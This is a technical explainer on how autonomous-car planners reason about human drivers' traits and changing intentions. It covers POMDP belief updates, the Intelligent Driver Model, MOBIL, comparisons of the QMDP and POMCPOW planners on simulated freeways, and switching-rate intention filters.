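# Planning for autonomous cars around human drivers whose intentions change

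## Why a self-driving car must reason about what other drivers intend

An autonomous (self-driving) car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake in place of a human driver. A part of that software called the planner chooses the car's path and speed a few seconds ahead. This is mostly a geometry problem on an empty road, but it is harder among human drivers because the best path depends on what they are about to do. A laser scanner can measure the distance to the next car, but as Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues write in *Intention-Aware Motion Planning*, engineers have no powerful "intention sensor".

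An autonomous car in a lane that is about to end has to move into the next lane, where a human driver is coming up slightly behind. There is barely enough room in front of the human's car. The human may slow down and let the autonomous car in, or speed up and close the gap. The human may also be undecided, and may choose only after seeing what the autonomous car does.

### Predicting first, planning second

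Most autonomous cars would handle this merge in a fixed sequence of steps. Perception software turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction software forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner then looks for a path that makes progress and stays clear of the forecast positions, and control software turns that path into steering and pedal commands. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, describe this sequence as still predominant in systems built from separate modules.

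Suppose the human is driving at a steady speed and the prediction software forecasts that this will continue. The planner treats the forecast as fixed and rejects every path into the lane ahead of the human as too close, which leaves only braking and waiting. The forecast may be right if the autonomous car stays where it is, but it leaves out how the human would respond if the car started to move over. For this reason, Distelzweig and colleagues argue that more accurate forecasting cannot solve the problem. In the extreme case, the planner finds no acceptable move and the car stays put, which roboticists call the frozen-robot problem. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, expect it in dense merges, narrow passages and left turns across oncoming traffic.

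Forecasting several possible futures instead of one does not remove the difficulty. If the other driver seems about equally likely to yield or close the gap, the planner can either plan for only one of these outcomes, which is unsafe, or guard against both, which again means waiting. Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) describe this dilemma in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*.

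Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, called the behaviour of cars that merely keep clear of everyone "defensive and opaque", and argued that a planner should instead use the fact that a car's actions change what people do. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) points out that defensive driving at least spared people from worrying about selfish robots, because the robots always got out of the way. Opacity is a separate problem. People read other drivers through small changes in speed and position, and a defensive car gives them few cues or misleading ones. Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren't, Argues Computer Scientist* describes a human driver who mistook the gap between two self-driving cars for a polite invitation to merge, when the software was only keeping a safe distance. Naidja, Rahal and colleagues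 (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, write that human drivers expect autonomous cars, among other things, to be aware of drivers' intentions and to behave in ways drivers can recognise and understand.

The opposite mistake is to assume that the human will give way. In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars pulled out in front of a bus. Google explained that "our test driver believed the bus was going to slow or stop", and Hackaday's *The Predictability Problem with Self-Driving Cars* (2016) adds that the car's software had apparently made the same assumption. A planner can make this mistake if its designers simply make each forecast of other drivers' behavior depend on the car's own plan. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that such forecasts lead to more aggressive driving.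 Mustafa and colleagues explain that the planner comes to rely on everyone else adapting.

A self-driving car has to work out what a particular driver means to do in a particular situation, because an average over all drivers can mislead it. *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2019) compares two everyday scenes. In the first, an autonomous car is about to pass a single slow car that will probably stay in the right-hand lane. In the second, two cars are in that lane and the rear one is faster, so it may well pull out. A planner that uses the same probability of pulling out for both scenes will be reckless in the second or needlessly slow in the first.

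### Traits and intentions

*A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) reviews 200 models of drivers and gives them a common vocabulary. A car's physical state is its position, orientation and velocity. A driver's internal state is everything inside the driver that shapes behaviour and that nobody can measure directly, including goals, habits and the driver's own picture of the traffic. The internal state changes as the driver takes in the scene, and the driver chooses actions based on it, but an outside observer sees only how the car moves as a result.

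An intention is the part of a driver's internal state that concerns what the driver currently means to do. In the merge, it is "let that car in" or "go first". Brown and colleagues distinguish intentions from traits, which affect how a driver carries out an intention. Models treat traits as fixed settings. The Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used formula for how one car follows another, has five: preferred speed, preferred time gap to the car ahead, minimum tolerable distance, maximum acceleration and preferred braking rate. Models of lane changing often add a politeness factor, the weight a driver gives to not slowing others down.

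During a merge, a driver's intention is easy to confuse with their driving style. A driver who holds a steady speed for a second may mean to go first, or may mean to yield but always brake late. A polite driver is more likely to yield but can still close the gap when late for work. An estimate of someone's preferred following distance is still useful a minute later, but an estimate of whether they mean to yield can be wrong after three seconds.

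Researchers use the word "intention" loosely, which matters when judging their claims. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues count a driver's level of caution at an uncontrolled intersection as an "intention". *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Hsu and Lee, 2018) does much the same with conservative and aggressive drivers. Under the definitions above, these are traits, so a planner with "intention" in its name may be estimating temperament.

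Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, studied lane changes on a simulated freeway among drivers who differed only in fixed traits. In their conclusion they suggested, but did not test, that planning around intentions would probably be even more powerful than planning around fixed traits, because it would enable "sophisticated interaction and communication between the autonomous cars and humans".

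### How long an intention lasts

Anyone who models intentions has to assume something about when they change, and researchers have made three quite different assumptions.

One assumption is that the human driver's intention stays fixed for the whole encounter. By the time the autonomous car draws level, the human has already decided whether to yield, and sticks to the decision. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, which they adopt to reduce the computation that planning requires. Brown and colleagues note that most motion-prediction models hold both intentions and traits fixed over the period they forecast. That seems reasonable for a forecast of a second or two, but it is doubtful for a whole merge, since the human decides partly in response to what the autonomous car does.

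A driver's intention can also change during the encounter. Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy, in *Identifying Modes of Intent from Driver Behaviors in Dynamic Environments* (2015), model a driver as moving between keeping a lane, preparing to change lane and changing lane. A driver who is preparing has started planning the change and is waiting for the right moment. In the merge, the human might start out intending to go first, then notice that the other lane is running out and yield.

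The last is that the intention holds during one encounter and changes before the next. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, imagine a person and an autonomous car with similar commutes who meet every day. The first time the car slows down, the person slows too. If there was no visible reason for it, the person drives around the car at the next meeting. Xie and colleagues write this as

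zⁱ⁺¹ ~ f( · | zⁱ, τⁱ)

where zⁱ is the person's strategy in encounter number i, τⁱ is the record of what happened in that encounter, and f gives the probabilities of the strategies the person may bring to the next one.

These assumptions concern different stretches of time, and more than one can be true of the same driver. A driver can change their mind halfway through a merge today and also hold a grudge tomorrow.

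### Writing the problem down

The usual mathematical form for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It describes a decision-maker that acts step by step while part of the situation stays out of sight. Sunberg and Kochenderfer define it by seven items, (S, A, T, R, O, Z, γ). For the merge these could be:

- S, the states. One state s consists of the positions and speeds of both cars together with the human's intention.
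- A, the actions, such as accelerating, holding speed, braking or starting to move over.
- T, the transition model. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s turns into state s′ when the autonomous car takes action a.
- R, the reward: points for getting into the lane before the old one ends, and penalties for forcing anyone to brake hard.
- O, the observations. The autonomous car observes positions and speeds, and never the intention.
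- Z, the observation model, which gives the probability of each observation in each state.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The planner cannot observe the whole state, so it works from a belief b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. If it could observe the whole state, O and Z would be unnecessary and the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). A policy picks an action for each belief, and solving the POMDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Under this criterion, information has value only to the extent that it helps with the driving. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues remark that the car's goal is to complete its task, so it should not collect more evidence about intentions than the task needs.

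The planner uses Bayes' rule to update its belief after each observation. In the rule's simplest form, the planner multiplies the old probability of each intention by how likely the observation would be under that intention, then rescales the results to add up to one. For example, suppose the planner starts with 0.5 on "yield" and 0.5 on "go first". Suppose also that in any given step, a driver who means to yield has a 60% chance of slowing slightly, and a driver who means to go first has a 20% chance. If the human's car slows slightly, the products are 0.30 and 0.10, so the new belief is 0.75 on "yield". A second slight slowing raises it to 0.90.

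Chakravarty and colleagues use the same rule for a lane merge with three intentions: yielding, merging aggressively and cruising neutrally. They also account for the different ways a driver can carry out one intention, such as yielding by slowing gradually or by braking suddenly. Their method calculates how well each variant fits the observation, then takes the weighted sum as the fit of the intention as a whole.

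When the state itself can change between observations, the update needs one more step:

b′(s′) = η · Z(o | a, s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum on the right updates the old belief using the transition model. The factor Z then weights each resulting state by how well it fits the new observation o, and η rescales the results so they sum to one. Suppose the human has a 10% chance of changing their mind at each step, in either direction. The belief of 0.75 on "yield" then falls to 0.70 before the human slows a second time, and that observation raises it to 0.875, rather than the 0.90 it would reach if the human's intention couldn't change.

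The transition model, T, therefore encodes the assumption about when drivers' intentions can change. If intentions are fixed for an encounter, T never changes them. If they can change within it, T gives them some chance of changing at every step. If they change only between encounters, T keeps them constant until the encounter is over.

### What watching can settle

A planner can reduce its epistemic uncertainty by gathering more information, but not its aleatory (or aleatoric) uncertainty. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives the example of a car whose mass an engineer knows only to be between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. This uncertainty is epistemic because further measurement would narrow it. Natural variation in how the car responds to the same force on different occasions is aleatory. Sunberg and Kochenderfer treat much of the uncertainty in driving as aleatory for practical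 purposes, but they class uncertainty about other drivers' internal states as epistemic because a planner can infer those states from behaviour.

How a planner models the human driver's intention changes its plan. A planner that treats the intention as random at every moment assumes it will learn nothing by watching the driver for the next two seconds, so it hedges. A planner that treats its best guess as fact is overconfident. A POMDP planner can more usefully start to move over, see how the human responds, and then either commit or drop back.

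Uncertainty can be reduced in two different ways, however. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) uses the term epistemic for gaps in the prediction model itself, such as a construction site with a layout that never appeared in the training data. More varied data can fill such gaps, but it can't reveal what a particular driver has just decided. Watching that driver closely can help with this, though it won't fix a model that was never trained on this kind of merge.

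The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is also not always clear. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that what counts as realistically reducible may be a philosophical question, but it matters in practice when drivers' intentions change. Observation can establish what a driver intends now, but not a decision the driver hasn't made yet. Even if the planner were certain that the driver now means to yield, a 10% chance of a change of mind at each step would lower the probability of "yield" to 0.90 after one step and 0.82 after two.

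Even the reducible part of the uncertainty may not shrink on its own. In Chen and colleagues' lane-change example, a conservative driver slows down when the autonomous car tries to merge, and an aggressive driver accelerates. If the autonomous car waits, both types of driver hold their speed, which gives the planner no information about which type it is facing.

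## Planning when each driver has fixed traits

Sunberg and Kochenderfer also simulated a freeway with conservative and aggressive drivers, to measure how much an autonomous car gains by inferring how the people around it drive. The car starts in the rightmost of four lanes and has to reach the leftmost within 1,000 metres, with up to ten other cars nearby. At 120 km/h, that leaves about 30 seconds for three lane changes. The planner makes a decision every 0.75 seconds. It can brake, or it can adjust or hold its speed with or without changing lanes.

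Cars in this simulation never crash. Sunberg and Kochenderfer found no suitable model of how human drivers interact just before a collision, so they used driver models that always stop in time and counted unsafe runs instead of crashes. A run is unsafe if any car, including the autonomous one, brakes harder than 4 m/s² or drops below 15 m/s (54 km/h).

### Two formulas for a driver

Two formulas make up each human driver in the simulation. The Intelligent Driver Model sets the driver's acceleration, and a model called MOBIL decides when the driver changes lanes. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used the Intelligent Driver Model to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. Its usual form is

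acceleration = m · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (g\*/g)²]

g\* = g₀ + h·v + v·Δv / (2√(m·d))

Here v is the driver's speed, g is the gap to the car ahead, and Δv is how fast the driver is closing on that car. The other quantities are traits: preferred speed v₀, maximum acceleration m, preferred time gap h, minimum gap at a standstill g₀, and preferred braking rate d.

On an empty road the gap is very large, so the last term in the brackets vanishes and the driver accelerates towards the preferred speed. Behind another car, the driver brakes if the actual gap g is much shorter than the desired gap g\*. The desired gap is longer when the driver is going faster than the car ahead. With the normal values below, a driver at 25 m/s (90 km/h) wants 39.5 metres behind a car moving at the same speed, but about 77 metres behind one that is 5 m/s slower.

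| Trait | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred speed (km/h) | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Preferred time gap (s) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Minimum distance at a standstill (m) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Preferred braking rate (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Politeness | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Hardest braking the driver will impose on a new follower (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
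| Gain needed to change lanes (m/s²) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Sunberg and Kochenderfer took these values from Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, and adjusted some so that the normal driver is exactly halfway between the other two.

The differences between drivers matter when the autonomous car cuts in. Suppose all three drivers are travelling at 25 m/s and the autonomous car merges 30 metres ahead at the same speed. According to the formula, the timid driver brakes at 2.3 m/s², the normal driver brakes at 1.5 m/s², and the aggressive driver keeps accelerating slightly. If the gap is only 20 metres, the timid and normal drivers both brake harder than 4 m/s², which makes the run unsafe, while the aggressive driver brakes at 1.5 m/s². The aggressive driver is therefore the best one to cut in front of on this freeway, because he accepts a shorter gap. The formula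 does not account for the possibility that an aggressive driver on a real road might speed up to keep the autonomous car out.

MOBIL stands for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes". A driver who is considering a lane change first checks that the new follower would not have to brake harder than a set limit. The driver then changes lanes if

gain(self) + p · [gain(new follower) + gain(old follower)] > threshold

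Each gain is that car's acceleration after the lane change minus its acceleration without it, and p is the politeness factor. In *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL*, the accelerations come from a car-following model, so MOBIL can reuse the Intelligent Driver Model's formula. Suppose a driver stuck behind a truck would gain 1.0 m/s² by changing lanes, the new follower would lose 0.9 m/s², and the old follower would be unaffected. An aggressive driver ignores the new follower's loss and changes lanes. A normal driver subtracts half the loss, which leaves 0.55 m/s², and also changes lanes. A timid driver subtracts all of it and stays in the lane, because the remaining 0.1 m/s² is below the timid threshold of 0.2 m/s².

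Politeness in MOBIL affects only the driver's own lane changes. A perfectly polite driver may decide not to pull out in front of someone, but never slows down to let someone else in.

When a new car appears in the simulation, the program draws a set of trait values that the car keeps until the run ends. Small random variations in acceleration make the driving less mechanical without changing the traits. *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression* (2023), which fits such models to recorded driving, also assumes that a driver's style stays constant within the stretch of road studied.

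Drivers' traits change slowly. Kesting and colleagues describe how drivers leave longer gaps after some time in a traffic jam. In their model, the preferred time gap can grow by up to 80%, and the driver adapts over about five minutes. If a normal driver suddenly came to a standstill, the preferred gap would grow only from 1.5 to about 1.6 seconds in the first half minute. Fixed traits are therefore a reasonable simplification for a 30-second run. Changes in intention are harder to leave out, since they can happen several times in that period.

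### How much there is to gain

Before building an elaborate planner, it helps to know how much a perfect one could achieve. In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) estimated this on an earlier version of the same freeway. They compared a planner that assumes everyone drives normally with one that knows every driver's exact trait values. In 500 simulations per setting, they recorded how long the car took to reach the left lane and how often anyone braked hard.

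When the drivers' traits were unrelated to one another and an average of 0.5 hard brakings per run was acceptable, the all-knowing planner reached the lane in half the time, 9 seconds sooner than the other planner. When both planners had to finish in 10 seconds on average, knowing the traits halved the number of hard brakings.

A real car has to estimate the traits instead. Sunberg and colleagues found that the simulated drivers spent most of their time near their preferred speeds, so the planner could soon work out those speeds. The traits that determine how a driver reacts to the autonomous car were much harder to estimate, because drivers with very different values for these traits move almost identically when they have plenty of room ahead. In that case, the term in the acceleration formula that contains the time gap, the standstill distance and the braking rate is close to zero.

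How much a planner can learn from a driver's speed therefore depends on whether traits go together. If everyone who likes to drive fast also follows closely and brakes late, a driver's speed reveals the other traits. Sunberg and colleagues tested one planner that acts on its single best guess of the traits and another that searches over many possible values. When a single "aggressiveness" value determined all the traits, both did as well as a planner that knew them. When the traits were independent, the searching planner closed about half of the gap between assuming that every driver was normal and knowing the traits, while the best-guess planner closed little of it.

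### Five planners on one freeway

In the later study, Sunberg and Kochenderfer compared five planners with an all-knowing one. They based all of them on the same search method, Monte Carlo tree search, so that differences in the results would come from how each planner handles uncertainty. The method simulates many possible sequences of the car's actions and the other drivers' responses, and runs more simulations of the actions that look promising. At every step, the planner ran 1,000 simulations reaching up to 30 seconds ahead, carried out the best first action, and then started again.

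Three of the planners also use a particle filter to estimate traits. The filter keeps thousands of guesses about each driver, predicts the driver's next movement from each guess, and gives more weight to guesses whose predictions were more accurate. It approximates the belief update described earlier, applied to traits that never change.

| Planner | How it treats drivers' traits now | What it assumes it will learn later |
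|---|---|---|
| Assume normal | Everyone has the normal values | Nothing, because it takes the traits as known |
| Naive MDP | The traits are random and change at every step | Nothing, because past behaviour says nothing about the next step |
| Mean state | The filter's average estimate is the truth | Nothing, because it takes the traits as known |
| QMDP | Any of the filter's guesses may be true | Every trait, exactly, after the next action |
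| POMCPOW | Any of the filter's guesses may be true | Whatever the other cars' movements would reveal, step by step |
| All-knowing | It has the true values | Nothing, because there is nothing left to learn |

QMDP is a shortcut for solving a POMDP. For each possible state s, it works out how good an action a would be if the planner knew the state from then on. It then averages these values over the belief b:

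Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a)

A QMDP plan is much easier to calculate than a full POMDP solution. But a QMDP planner never takes an action just to gain information, because its calculation treats all uncertainty as resolved after one step.

In the merge, suppose the human driver is equally likely to be someone who would leave room and someone who wouldn't. Moving over is worth 10 points with the first driver and −10 with the second, and staying put is worth 0. The car can also edge forward, which loses 1 point but reveals which driver it is facing. Edging forward is worth 4 points on average, because the car loses 1 and has an even chance of gaining 10. Waiting reveals nothing, so it can only delay those 4 points. But a QMDP planner values waiting at 5, because it assumes the driver's type will be known one step later. The car therefore waits, and since it has no new information at the next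 step, the same calculation makes it wait again.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, showed that some more sophisticated planners have the same weakness by accident. The other cars' speeds and positions vary continuously, so no two simulated futures produce the same observation. Each future then gets its own branch in the search, containing a single guess about the drivers' traits, which the planner treats as certain from then on. The searching planner from the first freeway study had this problem. Sunberg and Kochenderfer proved that a slightly modified version of it converges to the same choices as QMDP.

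They designed POMCPOW (partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening) to avoid this. It limits the number of branches and puts several guesses into each one, weighted by how well each fits that branch's observation. The simulations therefore preserve uncertainty, so the planner can account for the benefit of an action that would reduce it.

A test problem called Light Dark shows the difference. An agent on a number line has to stop at 0 but can measure its position accurately only near 10. It earns 100 points for stopping in the right place, loses 100 for stopping in the wrong one, and loses 1 point per step. POMCPOW first went toward 10 to find out where it was and scored 56.1 on average, while QMDP headed straight for 0 and scored −6.4.

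### What the planners achieved

Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested each planner with five different weights on avoiding unsafe events relative to reaching the lane, and simulated 5,000 runs per weight. The results show each planner's trade-off between safety and reaching the lane as a curve, so a planner isn't rated better only because it is more or less cautious.

Compared with the simple baselines, POMCPOW typically either halved the rate of unsafe runs or raised the success rate by half. The baseline that modeled every driver as normal often reached the left lane but caused many unsafe situations. The naive MDP planner, which planned as if it would never learn anything about the other drivers, could be very safe but reached the lane in at most 80% of runs.

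For two of the planners with poor models of the other drivers, a heavier penalty for unsafe events led to more unsafe runs at one point on the curve. This is probably because a cautious car takes longer to finish, which leaves more time for something to go wrong. Hard braking per kilometre fell as the penalty rose, which supports this explanation.

The advantage of the more elaborate planners depended on the correlation between traits:

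- At a correlation of 0, where each trait is independent, QMDP clearly beat planning on the average estimate, and POMCPOW clearly beat QMDP. All of them still fell well short of the all-knowing planner.
- At 1, where aggressiveness determines every trait, the three planners that estimate traits performed about equally well and nearly matched the all-knowing planner.
- At 0.75, the results fell between these extremes.

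So if real drivers' traits are strongly correlated, a filter and a simple planner are enough. Sunberg and colleagues called full correlation "rather unrealistic", but neither freeway study measured real drivers. *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2022) estimates all five of the model's traits together for individual drivers, so its method could be used to measure how strongly those traits are correlated.

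Sunberg and Kochenderfer also tested the planner with wrong assumptions about the population of drivers. Getting the correlation wrong did little harm. When drivers varied more than assumed, performance fell noticeably, both in absolute terms and compared with the all-knowing planner, but the planner lost almost nothing when they varied less. Sunberg and Kochenderfer therefore recommend assuming a wider range of drivers than the car is likely to meet.

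These results are good evidence for estimating traits but weaker evidence for planning in order to learn. POMCPOW beat QMDP only in some cases, because on these freeways the car could learn enough about the other drivers by watching them, without giving up any reward. In a similar lane-changing test in *Online algorithms for POMDPs*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer found that DESPOT, a planner that behaved much like QMDP on Light Dark, outscored POMCPOW by 36.0 to 30.9.

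All of the planners also had a large advantage over any real car, because they predicted the other drivers with the same two formulas that the simulation used to move them. Even the robustness tests changed only the distribution of the traits, not the formulas. Sunberg and Kochenderfer call the driver model the study's main weakness, since its inventors designed it to simulate large-scale traffic flow. Such a model can produce realistic traffic jams and still be wrong about what one driver does when a car edges towards their lane.

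### What fixed traits can and cannot produce

Sunberg and Kochenderfer add the more specific objection that their own model "neglects dynamic intentions of other drivers". The merge from a lane that is ending shows most clearly how much this leaves out.

If the autonomous car moves in front of a driver who follows the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL, the driver brakes by an amount that depends on their traits, or changes lanes if another lane is better. But the only inputs to the acceleration formula are the driver's own speed, the gap to the car ahead and the closing speed. While the autonomous car is still in its own lane, the human isn't following it and so has no reason to slow down for it. Kesting and colleagues treat cooperation by drivers in the target lane as a separate stage of a lane change, which comes before the decision about whether moving over is safe and worthwhile.

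A driver model can include cooperation without including intentions. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) does this by giving each driver one more fixed trait, a cooperation level between 0 and 1. The driver yields if the merging car's time to reach the merge point is less than the cooperation level multiplied by the driver's own time to reach it. At level 0 the driver ignores the merging car until it has passed the merge point. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022) uses the same model for the car behind the gap.

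A driver like this can appear to change their mind even though their rule and cooperation level stay the same. Suppose the cooperation level is 0.5, the human is 6 seconds from the merge point and the autonomous car is 4 seconds from it. The human would yield only if the autonomous car were less than 3 seconds away, so the human carries on. Three seconds later, if neither car has changed speed, the human is 3 seconds away and the autonomous car is 1 second away, so the human starts to yield.

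A driver who really changes their mind responds differently to the same situation. Someone who has been making room may remember an approaching exit and close the gap again, although neither car has done anything new. In a model with fixed traits, the same speeds and distances always lead to the same response, apart from random noise. That noise is a poor model of a change of mind because it varies independently at every step, whereas a driver who has decided to go first usually sticks to that for a few seconds. A filter for fixed traits would have to treat the reversal as noise or as an odd combination of traits, unless its designers allowed the hidden state to change.

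The drivers on this freeway cannot respond to an indicator or a wave, because neither formula has an input for one. A designer could add a rule that makes cooperative drivers slow down whenever a car in the next lane indicates, but drivers also use signals to agree on who goes first. After one driver waves another through, both act on the agreement even though their positions and speeds haven't changed. To represent this, a model needs a record of what each driver now intends to do, which a trait fixed for the whole run cannot provide.

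### The argument for modelling intentions

Sunberg and Kochenderfer didn't develop their suggestion that planning around intentions would enable richer communication. It seems to depend on four premises:

1. What a driver does over the next few seconds depends partly on an intention that can change during the encounter.
2. The autonomous car's movements and signals can help to change that intention.
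3. A planner can choose an action for the sake of some effect only if its model includes that effect.
4. A model with only fixed traits includes no effect on intentions.

A planner that models only fixed traits can therefore influence a driver physically, for instance by taking up the space ahead, but it cannot choose to brake early to show that it is giving way, as a planner that models intentions could.

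The premises are plausible, and the third is nearly true by definition. But they establish only that such a planner could communicate. For it to drive better, its model of how people change their minds has to be roughly right, it has to detect a change in time to act on it, and people have to understand the car's movements as the model predicts. In the robustness tests, performance fell when drivers varied more than the planner's model assumed, so a planner with a poor model of intentions might do worse than one that ignores them.

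Neither freeway study tested this. In 2017, Sunberg and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that accounting for drivers' specific intentions might be even more beneficial. In *Efficiency and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles through Planning with Uncertainty*, a summary of thesis work in progress, Sunberg noted that the experiments so far "only considered static internal states" and planned to study dynamic intentions before the thesis defence. The abstract of the finished thesis, *Safety and efficiency in autonomous vehicles through planning with uncertainty* (2018), describes the driving simulations and POMCPOW but doesn't mention dynamic intentions. In 2020, Sunberg and Kochenderfer again left dynamic intentions for future work.

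Other researchers, including Chakravarty and colleagues, have since made intentions the hidden variable, but that doesn't by itself make a planner act to find out what someone intends. *Vec-QMDP* (2026), a planner built for real-time driving, represents other drivers' intentions as possible paths over the next eight seconds and chooses actions with the QMDP approximation. It accounts for what each driver might do, but it places no value on learning which path a driver will take, so it won't give up time or comfort to find out.

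## Tracking an intention that changes

The trait filters on Sunberg and Kochenderfer's freeway could keep accumulating evidence for the whole run. This doesn't work for an intention, because older observations may reflect a plan the driver has since dropped. The filter has to give evidence less weight as it ages, and it is hard to choose how quickly.

### Predict, weigh, normalise

Let g be the planner's probability that the human in the merge means to go first rather than yield. With only these two intentions, the belief update given earlier comes down to three steps:

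1. Predict: ĝ = (1 − h)·g + h·(1 − g), where h is the chance that the driver has changed their mind since the last observation.
2. Weigh: multiply ĝ by P(o | go), the probability of the new observation o if the driver means to go, and 1 − ĝ by P(o | yield).
3. Normalise: divide both products by their sum.

Put together, the new probability of "go" is

g′ = P(o | go)·ĝ / [P(o | go)·ĝ + P(o | yield)·(1 − ĝ)]

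Suppose the planner starts with "go" and "yield" equally likely, then makes six observations, each three times as likely from a driver who means to go as from one who means to yield. The driver then changes their mind, and every later observation favours "yield" by 3 to 1. The table gives the planner's probability for "go" under three values of h.

| Chance of switching per step | After six observations for "go" | One contrary observation | Two | Three | Four |
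|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 99.4% | 95.3% | 84.8% | 63.9% | 36.8% |
| 10% | 94.7% | 66.7% | 36.6% | 17.7% | 9.6% |

Suppose a filter starts with even odds on whether a driver will "go" or "yield", and each observation shifts the odds by a factor of three. If the filter doesn't allow the intention to change, six observations that suggest "go" raise the odds on it to 729 to 1. If the driver then decides to yield, the filter needs six contrary observations to return to even odds and a seventh to favour "yield". By then the planner may have braked for a driver who was making room. A filter that allows a 10% chance of switching between observations favours "yield" after two contrary observations.

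The drawback is that this filter never reaches full certainty, even about a driver whose intention stays the same. The probability of "go" levels off at 94.8%, however many observations favour it. A planner that may move only at 99% certainty will therefore wait forever for such a driver.

Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, showed that this update is optimal when there are two alternatives and a fixed chance of switching. They write it in terms of L, the logarithm of the odds:

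Lₙ = ψ(Lₙ₋₁, h) + (log-likelihood ratio of observation n)

The function ψ is the prediction step. When h is 0, it leaves L unchanged, so evidence adds up without limit. When h is 0.5, earlier evidence has no effect. For values in between, ψ cannot exceed log[(1 − h)/h]. If the chance of switching is 10%, this limit corresponds to a probability of 90%, and only the latest observation can raise the belief above it.

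The trade-off is less severe when the evidence is strong. If each observation favoured one intention by 20 to 1, the filter with 10% switching would settle at 99.4% confidence in that intention and fall to 30% after a single contrary observation. Better cues therefore make the planner more certain and help it detect a change sooner.

The right value of h also depends on the time between observations. If a driver changes their mind about once every ten seconds, the chance is about 7% over a planning step of 0.75 seconds, but only 0.4% between frames of a camera that takes 25 per second. (A car that meets the same person every day also needs a second, slower rate for changes between meetings.)

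With more than two intentions, the planner needs a switching probability for every pair. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025) use a simple rule to set these probabilities for a robot that helps a person assemble parts. The person keeps the same intention with probability κ, and the other intentions share the remaining probability equally. They warn that models that assume a fixed intention can settle on one too early, before the person moves on to the next task. They also assume that the person chooses tasks regardless of what the robot does, because the person leads the team.

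In a merge, the human also responds to the autonomous car. If the switching probability h is constant, a filter can track a change in the driver's intention but can't relate it to the car's actions. Planning to win a driver's cooperation requires switching probabilities that depend on the car's action, P(new intention | old intention, action). The POMDP's transition model can include these probabilities, but they must still be estimated.

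### The filter on recorded traffic

In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering*, Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) tested a filter of this kind on highD, a collection of drone recordings covering about 45,000 kilometres of motorway driving. Their filter tracks whether a driver intends to keep the lane, change left or change right. Its inputs are the car's speed and acceleration, both along the road and sideways, and the distances and relative speeds of up to six neighbouring cars. They estimated the switching probabilities from the recordings.

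They tried two models for the weighing step. One describes the typical observations for each intention as a mixture of bell curves. The other is a classifier that outputs the probability of each intention given the observation. Dividing that probability by how common the intention was in the training data gives a weight the filter can use. The same division would work for a classifier trained to predict yielding.

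The classifier version was right 99.5% of the time when predicting one second ahead, 95.2% at four seconds and 89.2% at six. The filter contributed little to this accuracy, since a similar classifier that took in the last ten frames at once, without a filter, did about as well. But the filtered predictions changed about a third less often. They were also more likely to settle on the correct lane change up to about three seconds before the car crossed the line, and then stay there. This steadiness matters for a planner because every reversal can cause needless braking.

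Memory also helped when the sensors failed. In one test with the bell-curve model, Kılınç and colleagues removed all the information about the car for short periods. Accuracy was roughly 65% without a memory of earlier frames and around 85% with a memory of 3.2 seconds or more.

These figures may not carry over to real traffic, because the test sets contained far more lane changes than real traffic does. At four seconds, the classifier version wrongly predicted a lane change in 1.7% of lane-keeping cases. If one moment in fifty on a real motorway comes shortly before a lane change, nearly half of its lane-change warnings would be false.

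The definition of intention is a bigger limitation. Kılınç and colleagues count a driver as intending to move into the left lane if and only if the car does so within the prediction period. A driver who prepares to pull out, sees the gap close and gives up therefore counts as having intended to stay in their lane all along. The results show how well the filter predicts lane changes, but give little indication of how quickly it detects a change of mind.

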